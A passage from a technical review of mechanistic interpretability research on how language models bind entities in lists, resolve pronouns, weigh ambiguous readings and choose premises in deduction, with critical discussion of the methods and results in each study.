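| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The last two rows rule out most other explanations. An intervention that only damaged the model would do more damage when applied twice, but the second swap cancels the first. Binding therefore depends on a specific direction in activation space, at least for two pairs. However, Feng and Steinhardt changed the residual stream at these tokens in every layer at once, so we can't tell from this experiment how many heads write or read the tags.

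The distance between tags also matters. When Feng and Steinhardt moved the second pair's tag close to the first pair's, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the level of guessing. Tags that were far apart worked well, even at points in the space that don't correspond to any pair's usual tag. Tags also carried over between tasks. On lists of three people and countries, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 and tags from a task about fruit gave 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags and 0.30 with no tags. However, the same models used a different mechanism on a question-answering task, which the researchers call direct binding.

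Simple addition is enough here because every word has its own token position. It would fail if one vector had to hold a whole sentence, since "actor" plus "chef" is the same sum whoever sees whom. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider an older proposal, in which each word is multiplied by a vector for its role before everything is added up. Let "actor" be $(1,0)$ and "chef" $(0,1)$, and let the subject and object roles also be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The outer products then sum to different matrices:

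$$\text{actor sees chef: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{chef sees actor: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A formula of this kind explained over 60% of the variance in the vector at the final full stop in three language models, and over 90% in models built to represent sentences. So one vector can represent several entities separately, even though no single neuron represents any of them.

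### The seven-box circuit

Prakash and colleagues studied which heads perform the lookup in Llama-7B. Their prompts name the box and ask for the object, instead of the reverse, as in "Box F contains the". The circuit they found has 72 heads in four groups. Structure readers act where "F" first appears in the list and collect information about that part of the list. Position detectors use this information at the "F" in the question to determine where in the list the box appeared. Position transmitters carry the result to the last token. Value fetchers use it to attend to the right object and copy that object to the output.

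The researchers tested whether the middle groups carry a position by using pairs of prompts that shared no box or object words. In one pair, the first prompt lists a book, a cup and a computer and asks about the third box, and the second lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first box. If heads patched from the first prompt into the second carry a position, the model should answer "cross", the third object in the second prompt. About 70% of the heads in each of the two middle groups passed this test, while all the value fetchers carried the object itself. The researchers couldn't establish what the structure readers carry.

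This finding and Feng and Steinhardt's finding that binding does not depend on position can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Feng and Steinhardt altered the position embeddings so that the two people traded places in the text, and the model's answers barely changed. They were testing the position of a token, while Prakash and colleagues were testing the order of the pairs. A tag can mark a pair as second without recording that the pair began at the twelfth token.

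A more serious problem is that the two prompts had no objects in common. If the heads had carried a pointer to the word "computer" as well as a position, the pointer would have matched nothing in the other prompt, and only the position could have changed the answer.

### Three routes through one list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this problem because their mismatched lists contain the same items in different arrangements. Here is one of their pairs:

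| | 1st pair | 2nd pair | 3rd pair | 4th pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | bottle, C | pen, A | ball, Q | rock, N | Where is the rock? |
| Other prompt | bottle, Q | ball, A | pen, C | rock, N | Where is the pen? |

As before, they patched the last token from the other prompt into the original, where the right answer is N. The positional mechanism gives Q (the third box), the lexical mechanism gives A (the pen's box in the original), and the reflexive mechanism gives C (the other prompt's answer).

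The reflexive route is useful because attention only reaches earlier words. The original list mentions "ball" before "Q", so the model can store "ball" along with "Q" when it reads "Q". A later question about the ball can then find "Q" directly. This doesn't work for a question about what box Q contains, because the model had not yet read "Q" when it processed "ball" and so could not store "Q" there. The model can instead store a pointer to "ball" at "Q", retrieve it when the question mentions box Q, and follow it back to "ball".

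Experiments that blocked attention between tokens supported this account. When the answer came first in its group, Gemma-2-2B depended on attention from the entity in the question to the same entity in the list. Blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later in the group, blocking attention from the question's entity to every entity in the list, in all layers, left accuracy at 90%.

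To check that the patch carried a pointer and not just the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also changed the other prompt so that its answer appeared nowhere in the original. When they patched the last layer before retrieval, the model did not give that answer, as expected if the pointer had no target. When they patched one layer later, after the lookup, the model gave that answer. When the lexical or reflexive target was missing, the model relied on position alone. This may be why Prakash and colleagues found only position. Their question puts the answer first in its pair, where the reflexive route matters most, and their prompts contained no target for a pointer.

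### What changes as the list grows

With 20 groups of entities, position almost completely determined the answer when the patched position was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers were near misses, such as the entity from an adjacent group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of groups from 3 to 20 in two models. As the list grew, the positional mechanism became weaker in the middle, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms took over there. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in all ten tasks for the two models tested on every task.

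Longer lists also have more words, so the shorter lists were padded with filler sentences to match the longest. The padding barely changed the results, so the number of entities matters more than the length of the text. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the model had almost no usable positional information about the first half of the list, except for the first group.

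The tags may explain these near misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read an entity's position in the list from its activations. The classifier separated the first and last groups easily, but the middle groups overlapped, especially in longer lists. If the model has trouble telling nearby tags apart, as Feng and Steinhardt found, this overlap would produce the near misses.

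To see how much each route contributes, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of group $i$ after a patch. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ can vary along the list. The other two terms add weight to a single group. The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers on lists of 20 groups, each naming a person, a kind of music and an instrument. They then scored the similarity of the predicted and actual probabilities from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

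| Version of the formula | Answer is first in its group | Answer is second | Answer is third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

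Much of the failure of the older, purely positional account comes from assuming that position picks out exactly one group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that this account averages 0.44, which is worse than treating every group as equally likely. When position is instead modelled as a bell curve over the groups, it averages about 0.76 on its own. The other two mechanisms close most of the remaining gap.

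The weights also come from an artificial conflict, in which the researchers made the three mechanisms point to different groups. When they made the positional mechanism agree with the more important of the other two, the model consistently chose the group both pointed to. On an ordinary prompt all three agree, so a noisy positional signal does little harm as long as another mechanism gives a sharp one.

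### The technician and the customer

Training gives a model little basis for favoring one pairing of boxes and objects over another, but with people it creates biases that can conflict with the text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a task in which the model must keep using the pronoun the text has given a person. A prompt begins "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day." It then introduces a customer who "felt energetic; she had slept deeply". In the last sentence, "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair", the model must choose between "he", "she" and "they".

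There are three candidate mechanisms, and on this prompt each gives a different answer:

- Group binding links the technician to the pronoun in the text, and gives "they".
- Recency repeats the latest pronoun, and gives "she".
- Stereotype uses the pronoun that the model associates with technicians, and gives "he".

Trinley and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Without the customer, the models answered between 52% and 94% of prompts correctly. Adding the customer lowered the accuracy of all ten, to between 43% and 82%. Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 90% to 49%.

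In six of the models, the researchers then used distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the residual stream that carry a chosen variable. For each mechanism, they patched along those directions and measured how often the answer changed as that mechanism predicts. At the best layer, the rate was 0.62 to 1.00 for binding, 0.64 to 1.00 for recency and 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype.

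Trinley and colleagues report three separable subspaces, but their own check supports only two. They applied the directions found for each mechanism to prompts designed to isolate the others. The binding and stereotype directions tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts, while the recency directions behaved differently. In the examples they print, the prompt that supplies the patched activations leaves out the customer, so the technician's pronoun is also the most recent one and the prompt doesn't distinguish binding from recency.

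### How much does the mixture explain?

Trinley and colleagues went on to fit a formula like the one for lists. If binding, recency and stereotype predict the pronouns $g$, $r$ and $s$, the score for pronoun $a$ is

$$\text{logit}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a=g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=s\}$$

They report that the three mechanisms together explain 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour. These figures are similarities between two probability distributions, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as before, and not shares of predictions. With only three pronouns, it is easy to score highly. If a model gives the three pronouns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a formula that gives each a third already scores 0.92. Gur-Arieh and colleagues included such a baseline for their lists, but Trinley and colleagues compared the full formula only with reduced versions of itself. Those did nearly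 as well, as these five models show:

| Model | All three | Without binding | Stereotype only | Recency only | Binding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.966 | 0.949 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.960 | 0.908 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.700 |

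Across all ten models, 29 of the 30 single-mechanism formulas scored at least 0.856. For OLMo-2-13B, binding alone scored slightly higher than all three mechanisms together. The full formula would have matched that score with the other two weights set to zero, so the fitting procedure evidently did not always find the best weights for new data, or perhaps for any data.

Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency and stereotype contribute most and that binding contributes little. Their formula favours this conclusion, because recency and stereotype have three weights each, one per pronoun, and binding has only one. The extra weights can capture a model's general tendency to favour a particular pronoun, which is sometimes hard to distinguish from a stereotype. When the researchers tested OLMo-2-1B on occupations without any context, it favoured "he" for every one of them, including nurses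 and receptionists. OLMo-2-7B favoured "she" for almost all, including surgeons and firefighters.

The accuracy figures also count against the conclusion, at least for the better models. The customer's pronoun always differs from the technician's, so a model that repeated the latest pronoun would get every prompt with a customer wrong. Gemma-2-9B got 80% of those prompts right. It was right 81% of the time when the answer was "they", a pronoun it did not associate with any of the occupations. Neither repeating the latest pronoun nor following stereotypes can produce those answers, so the model must be using something like binding.

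### Removing the copying heads

Trinley and colleagues looked for the heads behind these mechanisms. They expected two kinds of copying. In concept copying, a head would retrieve the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, which both binding and stereotype could use. In token copying, a head would repeat a recent pronoun. To find the heads, they swapped the order of the technician's and the customer's sentences and patched one head at a time at the last token. They scored each head for concept copying by the change in the probability of the technician's pronoun, and for token copying by the change in the probability of the customer's. They then set the highest-scoring heads to zero, one after another, on new prompts.

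For two of the models, the reported changes in token-copying accuracy don't match the reported accuracies before and after, so the table gives the accuracies instead. The "random" columns give the change after removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Random | Token heads removed | Accuracy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | −0.04 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 | −0.04 |
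| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | −0.07 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 | −0.22 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 0.00 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 | −0.01 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 0.00 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | −0.02 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | −0.07 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 | −0.05 |

Concept copying depends on fairly few heads in most of these models. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 11 heads lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, well below the one in three expected from guessing. The model therefore systematically chose a wrong pronoun, as one would expect if another mechanism took over. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing the top 11 heads did no more damage than removing random ones. Its concept copying may be spread across many heads or have backups.

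Each test used only 50 prompts, so one prompt changes the accuracy by 0.02. A sample this small is enough to establish a drop of 0.78, which is 39 prompts, but the drop in Gemma-2-9B is only six prompts. The 50 prompts also seem to have been unusually easy, since OLMo-2-1B got 94% of them right before any removal, compared with 43% of all prompts with a customer.

The evidence that token copying is spread over many heads is weaker. Accuracy in OLMo-2-1B fell from 0.80 to 0.44 only after 72 heads were removed. Removing 72 random heads lowered it by 0.22, so the specific role of the original 72 accounts for the other 0.14 of the drop. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. If that head was copying the wrong pronoun, token copying in this model is concentrated almost entirely in one head.

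It's also unclear whether the test found heads that copy the latest pronoun. In the printed example, the prompt that supplies the clean activations ends with the technician's "he", but the score measures how much a head raises the customer's "she". A head that copied the latest pronoun would lower that score. The improvements in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B suggest that some heads work against the right answer, but they don't establish how many heads recency depends on.

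### A few heads for "them"

Some pronouns refer to two people at once. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) gave models sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which "them" can complete. Replacing "sister" with "bike" makes "her" the better continuation. They kept the first kind of prompt only when the model predicted the plural, and patched in activations from the second kind.

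In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 attention heads, they identified a handful that seem to do most of the work:

- A head in layer 13 (L13H6) attends from each pronoun to the person it refers to, for instance from "he" to "John". It accounts for about 25% of the probability difference.
- A head in layer 17 (L17H9) attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". When the phrase is "Mary and her bike", its attention stops at "her".
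- Two heads in layer 23 (L23H12 and L23H13) attend to both people, and have the largest effect on the pronoun. Layer 23 was the only layer whose attention heads affected the output directly.

The more the layer 23 heads attended to the second entity relative to the first, the more the model preferred the plural, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. When "with" joined the two people instead of "and", the model was less likely to use a plural, and L17H9 barely attended to the second person named. Dang and colleagues found similar heads in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 medium.

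This is the most concentrated mechanism in any of these studies, but the task is also the simplest. Each prompt joins two entities with a conjunction, and the model only has to classify them as a group or not. The two kinds of prompt differ in one word, so the experiment can only find heads that respond to the difference between a sister and a bike. A model could detect that difference without keeping track of which entity is which.

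Dang and colleagues also noised heads one at a time, which is the method most likely to miss heads that can replace each other. They did not test whether the circuit works alone by removing everything outside it, and they say the circuit may be incomplete and may not be specific to reference. A late MLP block also had a strong effect, but they don't know what it does. All three models are small. The results are good evidence that these heads matter, but much weaker evidence that few other heads do.

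### Choosing a premise and a rule

Deductive reasoning is a harder test because the model has to find the right items among many and then combine them. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, used prompts with 8 to 18 facts and if-then rules, plus worked examples. For example, if F and K are known and a rule derives E from them, the model writes a step that names F, K and the rule, and adds E to the known facts. In each step, models are often uncertain about which premise to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply.

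For each decision, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact, rule or premise. They patched heads at two places. Heads that matter at the token just before the decision make the decision, and heads that matter at the tokens where the prompts differ read the information used to make it.

The decisions were concentrated in a small share of attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the clean values of 30 heads, about 3% of the total, into a corrupted run restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing a premise or a rule. The same share of heads had similar effects in the other models. For deciding whether to stop adding premises, the top heads restored roughly 60% to 85% of the difference. Corrupting the decision heads in a clean run removed most of the behaviour. One head by itself restored over 30% of the effect for rule selection in Llama-3.1-8B.

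The reading heads were in earlier layers and, except for those that read the selected premise, had much smaller effects. Keeping the top ones didn't restore the behaviour, and corrupting them didn't destroy it. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many heads read the same information, so that others make up for any that are missing.

That is plausible, but their ranking may exaggerate the contrast. They chose the top heads by denoising, which largely missed the early heads in the IOI circuit. If the model needs several reading heads together, denoising could also have missed the reading heads whose corruption would do the most damage.

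Nguyen and colleagues zeroed about 3% of all heads, chosen from the reading and decision heads for all three decisions, and the share of correct reasoning steps fell to nearly zero in every model. The models still wrote steps in the right format, but the steps no longer followed from the facts. Zeroing the same number of random heads from the same layers did far less damage. Zeroing the selected heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though by much less. These heads therefore aren't used only for deduction, and zeroing them may also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to deduction.

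### Do more entities mean more distribution?

Only Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the list while keeping the task the same. They found that position is nearly enough to tell a few entities apart, but that with 20 the model also needs the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, especially in the middle of the list. This agrees with the finding that circuits for one box position often fail at another.

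Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at the last token, through which all three signals pass, so their results don't show that more heads are involved. The three mechanisms might use separate sets of heads or largely the same ones, and the total number of heads could be large or small in either case. A longer list could change how much each mechanism contributes without involving more heads.

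Comparing head counts across studies doesn't settle this either. The plural circuit has about four heads for two people, and the box circuit has 72 for seven boxes, but the studies used different models, tasks, methods and thresholds. The count can also change when the number of entities stays the same. Prakash and colleagues repeated their search in two versions of Llama-7B with further training on arithmetic, one from other researchers and one of their own. Both versions answered 82% of the box prompts correctly, up from 66% for the original model, and their circuits had 175 heads each for the same seven boxes. The original 72 heads still gave 73% and 72% accuracy in the two versions, and the added heads seemed to do the same jobs.

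The reasoning results are evidence against any simple rule. Those prompts contain more items than most of the box lists, yet about 30 heads are nearly enough to choose a premise or a rule. If any part of that task is spread out, it is reading the facts rather than making the choice. The pronoun study can add little because its prompts mention at most two people and its head tests did not vary that number.

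A direct test of whether more entities require more components would give one model lists of 2 to 20 pairs and find the smallest set of heads that reaches a fixed faithfulness at each length and position. If that set grows for the middle of long lists, the model does use more components for more entities. If the set stays the same size while the balance between the three mechanisms shifts, a circuit found on short lists could contain all the right heads, but the account of what they do could be wrong for long lists.

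## What happens when the input has more than one reading?

"The chef cut the pizza with the" could continue with "knife" or "olives", depending on whether the "with" phrase describes the cutting or the pizza. The prompt is consistent with both readings. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) tests Gemma-2 on prompts like this and treats the ambiguity as a choice between two continuations.

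In other sentences, the ambiguity is temporary. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", "the deer" seems to be the object of "hunted" until "ran" makes it the subject of a new clause. The model can also be unsure about a question that has one meaning and one right answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" In all these cases the model may divide its probability between two answers, but the cases cause different problems for patching.

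### Measuring an effect without a right answer

The pizza prompt has no wrong answer, so the researcher has to choose a direction for the logit difference, for instance the logit of "knife" minus the logit of "olives". The choice does no harm on a single prompt, but it can on an average. Suppose a head adds 2 to the difference on half of a set of such prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half:

$$\text{average effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}(+2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 0$$

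The head would come last in any ranking by average effect, although it influences every answer. If it were the only component that mattered, the model's average preference would also be 0 whether or not the head was corrupted, so faithfulness would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

If the surrounding text favours one reading of each prompt, the researcher can measure that reading's score minus the other's, which makes the head's effect +2 on every prompt. This doesn't work when the text stays ambiguous. Averaging the absolute effects would find the head, but it would also pick up heads whose effects are just noise. Grouping the prompts before looking for circuits, as Rai and colleagues do, could separate the two halves. It wouldn't help with a head that keeps both readings available by raising "knife" and "olives" by 2 each on the same prompt, because that head's effect on the logit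 difference is always zero.

The corrupted prompt also determines which reading the experiment is about. Replacing "cut" with "liked" rules out the knife, so patching finds components that support the first reading. Replacing "pizza" with "ribbon" rules out the olives, so patching finds components that support the second.

A temporarily ambiguous input eventually has a right answer, but a component that supported the wrong reading early on may have been making the best prediction at the time. When the model is merely unsure, one answer is right throughout, but its lead over the alternatives is small, so many different interventions can change the model's answer.

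### Garden-path sentences

Linguists call a sentence like the one about the deer a garden-path sentence, because it leads the reader towards a structure that turns out to be wrong. Hanna and Mueller studied two kinds in the models Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. In the first, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes the bill the object of "signed", or with "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause. In the second, "The guitarist knew the song" can end with a full stop, which makes the song the object of "knew", or continue with "was", which makes it a subject. Both models favoured the garden-path reading, with the noun as object, for the first kind and the subject reading for the second.

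They looked for features rather than heads. Features are directions in the model's activations that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, identifies. In Pythia-70m, they found 65 features that affected the choice for the first kind of sentence and 155 for the second, and labelled them by hand. Most were in the early layers and responded to a single word, such as "the". Some later ones responded to subjects, to objects, or to places where a subordinate clause could end.

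To test these labels, Hanna and Mueller switched off the object features, set the subject features to 2.0 at the last noun, and made a similar change to the clause-ending features. This reversed the model's usual preference for the garden-path reading of "signed the bill". The opposite change reversed its preference on "knew the song", and changing random features had no effect. The result held on nearly 8,000 more sentences of each kind. However, 2.0 is five to seven times the average activation of such features on ambiguous sentences, so the test shows that they can determine the reading when unusually strong, but is weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute.

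Features for both readings were active on the ambiguous sentences, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. At least some sentences must have activated features for both, because on average more than half of the features for each reading were active, and the two shares add up to more than 1. The average activations alone don't establish this, since a model that committed to one reading on some sentences and to the other on the rest could produce them. Hanna and Mueller also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads grammatical relations from the residual stream. It gave both readings some probability, but this adds little because it did the same for most sentences that allow only one reading.

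There is a theoretical reason to expect models to weigh several readings. As Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, point out, the best prediction of the next word $w$ averages over all possible structures $s$ of the text so far:

$$P(w \mid \text{text}) = \sum_s P(w \mid s, \text{text})\,P(s \mid \text{text})$$

If the object reading of "the bill" has a probability of 0.8 and rules out "was", and the other reading has a probability of 0.2 and gives "was" a probability of 0.3, then "was" should get a probability of 0.06. A model that used only the likelier reading would give it 0. However, a model might learn to output 0.06 without representing the two structures separately. Timkey and colleagues say that how many readings language models represent is poorly understood.

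A model's behaviour doesn't easily show whether it has kept several readings open. Garden-path sentences surprise language models much less than the delays of human readers would suggest, possibly because models hold more readings at once. Timkey and colleagues tested this explanation with a kind of network that builds explicit parses, letting it keep between 1 and 1,000. Keeping fewer increased its surprise, but even the largest effects were orders of magnitude smaller than those in people. Mild surprise is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept several readings open.

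Hanna and Mueller's circuits were much less convincing than the features they were built from. Faithfulness in Pythia-70m was 0.20 for "knew the song" and 3.48 for "signed the bill". In Gemma-2-2b it was 0.07 and 0.23. They think the circuit that scored 3.48 lacks many features that favour the garden-path reading. A score above 1 is easy to produce when two readings compete. Suppose the features for one reading add 5 to the logit difference and those for the other subtract 4, leaving 1. A circuit with all of the first group and half of the second produces a difference of 3, three times the full model's.

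Bringing faithfulness close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and over a thousand in Gemma-2-2b. The preference between two readings therefore seems to be spread over many features, even though a researcher can reverse it by turning up a few of them far enough.

### What becomes of the abandoned reading

A transformer that reads from left to right can't go back and change what it computed at earlier words. When it reaches "ran", it has already processed "the deer" as the thing the man hunted, and later words can still attend to that result. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested whether this first reading affects how the model reads later text. Ding gave the model a garden-path sentence followed by a fragment such as "While the nurse washed the baby", then measured how strongly the model favoured the baby as the object of "washed".

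Finding a comparison sentence was difficult. A comma after "hunted" removes the ambiguity but also changes the punctuation. Replacing "hunted" with "slept", which can't take an object, changes the verb. Ding combined both changes. If $X$ is the measure after each version of the sentence, and the commas in the last two labels stand for a comma after the verb, the effect of the abandoned reading is

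$$A = (X_{\text{hunted}} - X_{\text{slept}}) - (X_{\text{hunted,}} - X_{\text{slept,}})$$

The sentences within each pair of brackets have the same punctuation, and the same two verbs appear in both pairs. The part that remains requires both a verb that can take an object and no comma to stop it from taking one.

The effect was positive in all 22 models in the main experiment, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. On average it roughly doubled the odds of the object reading in the new sentence, which is 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object. Without the controls, the result can reverse. After a garden-path sentence, Llama-3.1-70B completed "While the nurse washed" with an object 17.6 percentage points less often than after the version with a comma, because models often imitated the garden-path sentence by writing another one. When Ding left those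 completions out, the difference was positive in all 12 models tested.

Ding also measured how improbable the settling word of a second garden-path sentence was to the models. The average effect was close to zero, though it was reliably positive in five models and reliably negative in four. As with the head that adds 2 and subtracts 2, the average hid two opposing effects. In all 22 models, a higher probability of an object in the first sentence went with a higher probability of one in the second. But in 21 of the 22, the more improbable the word "ran" had been, the lower the probability of an object in the second sentence.

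Ding tested where later text gets the abandoned reading by replacing the residual stream at "the deer", in every layer, with its values from the version with a comma. Across nine models this left 37% of the effect, and in the two largest it left no clear trace. Replacing the values at "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. The abandoned reading is therefore concentrated at "the deer", though it is less concentrated within the vectors there. A probe found a direction that separated objects from subjects, but in six of seven models, moving the vectors along it removed less of the effect than replacing them entirely. Because Ding replaced whole vectors in every layer, the experiment doesn't show how many heads are involved.

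Models seem to answer comprehension questions using different mechanisms from those that determine how they read the sentence. Gemma-2-2b can answer questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after a garden-path sentence better than chance. Hanna and Mueller found that at most 0.2% of the features behind its answers overlapped with those that had determined the reading. Many simply promoted "Yes" or "No". Similarly, Ding found that the sentences with the most wrong answers were not the ones whose abandoned reading most affected later text. A researcher who used the questions to find the circuit for the reading would mostly find a circuit for answering questions.

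### One word that settles a pronoun

The earlier paper *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) studies pronouns whose meaning depends on a single later word. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul, but if the last word is "available", "he" is George. Sentence pairs like this are called Winograd schemas. Yamakoshi and colleagues hid the pronoun and patched activations between the two versions in ALBERT, an older model that reads the words on both sides of a gap.

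They compared these pairs with ones that grammar alone could settle. In "They tried to call George but ___ weren't", the verb is plural, so the pronoun must refer to "they". Information from the verb went directly to the hidden pronoun. Information from "successful" or "available" went first to other parts of the sentence, such as "tried to call" and the comma, then to the two names, and then to the pronoun. Some heads took part in both routes, but at different layers and words.

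Just over a third of the heads (23 of 64) had a significant effect somewhere in the sentence, though Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that this count has the usual limits of single-component tests. The main results also come only from pairs on which ALBERT got both versions right, and without the grammatical cue it did so for only 31.5% of pairs. ALBERT processes the whole sentence at once, so it never has to predict a word before seeing the one that determines what the pronoun refers to. Its two routes may therefore not exist in models that process text from left to right.

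In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", the first word shows whether "lamb" means the meat or the animal. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found heads in two Pythia models that attend from "lamb" back to that word. Ablating these heads made the models worse at distinguishing the two meanings, particularly the model with 14 million parameters. The model with 410 million parameters had more such heads, so the remaining ones may have compensated for those ablated. Rivière and Trott conclude that several mechanisms contribute to distinguishing the meanings.

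### Matching objects or relations

The best evidence for a concentrated choice between two lasting readings comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed such models two pictures and called both "a XXX". Each picture might contain a small shape, a large one and another small one. The model then had to choose which of two new pictures was also a XXX. One repeated the pattern with new shapes, and the other reused the old shapes but broke the pattern. Neither answer is objectively correct, but people choose the pattern more often as they grow up.

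Models differed widely in how often they chose the pattern. When they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, Gemma-4-E2B chose it 26% of the time and the much larger Gemma-4-31B always did. In the models that leaned towards the pattern, early layers represented pictures as similar when they shared objects, and later layers when they shared a pattern. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that two circuits compete, one for objects and one for relations.

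They then patched one head at a time in Gemma-4-26B, using the same pictures in the opposite order as the corrupted prompt. Most heads had almost no effect. One in layer 28 (L28H12) strongly supported the pattern, and one in layer 12 (L12H11) supported the objects. In six other models, too, a few heads carried most of the effect in favour of the pattern. Setting heads to zero in Gemma-4-26B gave these results:

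| Heads removed | Chose the pattern, answering directly | Chose the pattern, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50% | 100% |

Three heads are therefore necessary for the direct answer but not for the answer after written reasoning. A circuit that is complete for one way of answering can be irrelevant to another, even when the pictures, question and final answer are the same. Minegishi and colleagues do not establish how the model reaches its answer through written reasoning.

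It is less clear that the three heads belong to a circuit for relations. If removing them had left a competing object circuit to determine the answer, the model should have chosen the reused objects nearly every time. Instead it chose the pattern exactly half the time, which is also how a model that always answered "A" would score, since every trial appeared in both orders. The heads may therefore carry the letter of the chosen picture to the output after earlier components have made the choice. The patching experiment can't exclude this, because reversing the pictures also reverses the letters. But zeroing the same heads lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles without lettered answers, by more than zeroing random heads did, so they must do something besides choosing between A and B. The removal test also had only 30 trials, each shown in two orders.

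A model could also detect that a question is ambiguous without working out its possible readings. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes to separate questions that lack a detail, such as a time or place, from questions that include it. The probes were 91% to 97% accurate in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and as few as one neuron carried enough information for the task. Changing such neurons made the models more likely to decline to answer or to ask for clarification. However, the signal may partly reflect whether the question mentions a date or a place, and it does not show where the model represents the possible answers.

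### When the model is merely unsure

The Lion King question has only one reading, but the model has to identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as the killer of Simba's father. The AI company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle of this kind from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026) asked in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* how many neurons such a change requires and whether different neurons could also produce it.

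Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions and kept those that each of three small models answered correctly by a sufficient margin. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counts as flipped if the logit of "Simba" then exceeds that of "Scar", the answer to the full question. A group of 12 neurons has $2^{12}$ = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

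| Model | Chains tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Size of the smallest flipping subset | Chains with two flipping subsets that share no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 | 7 |
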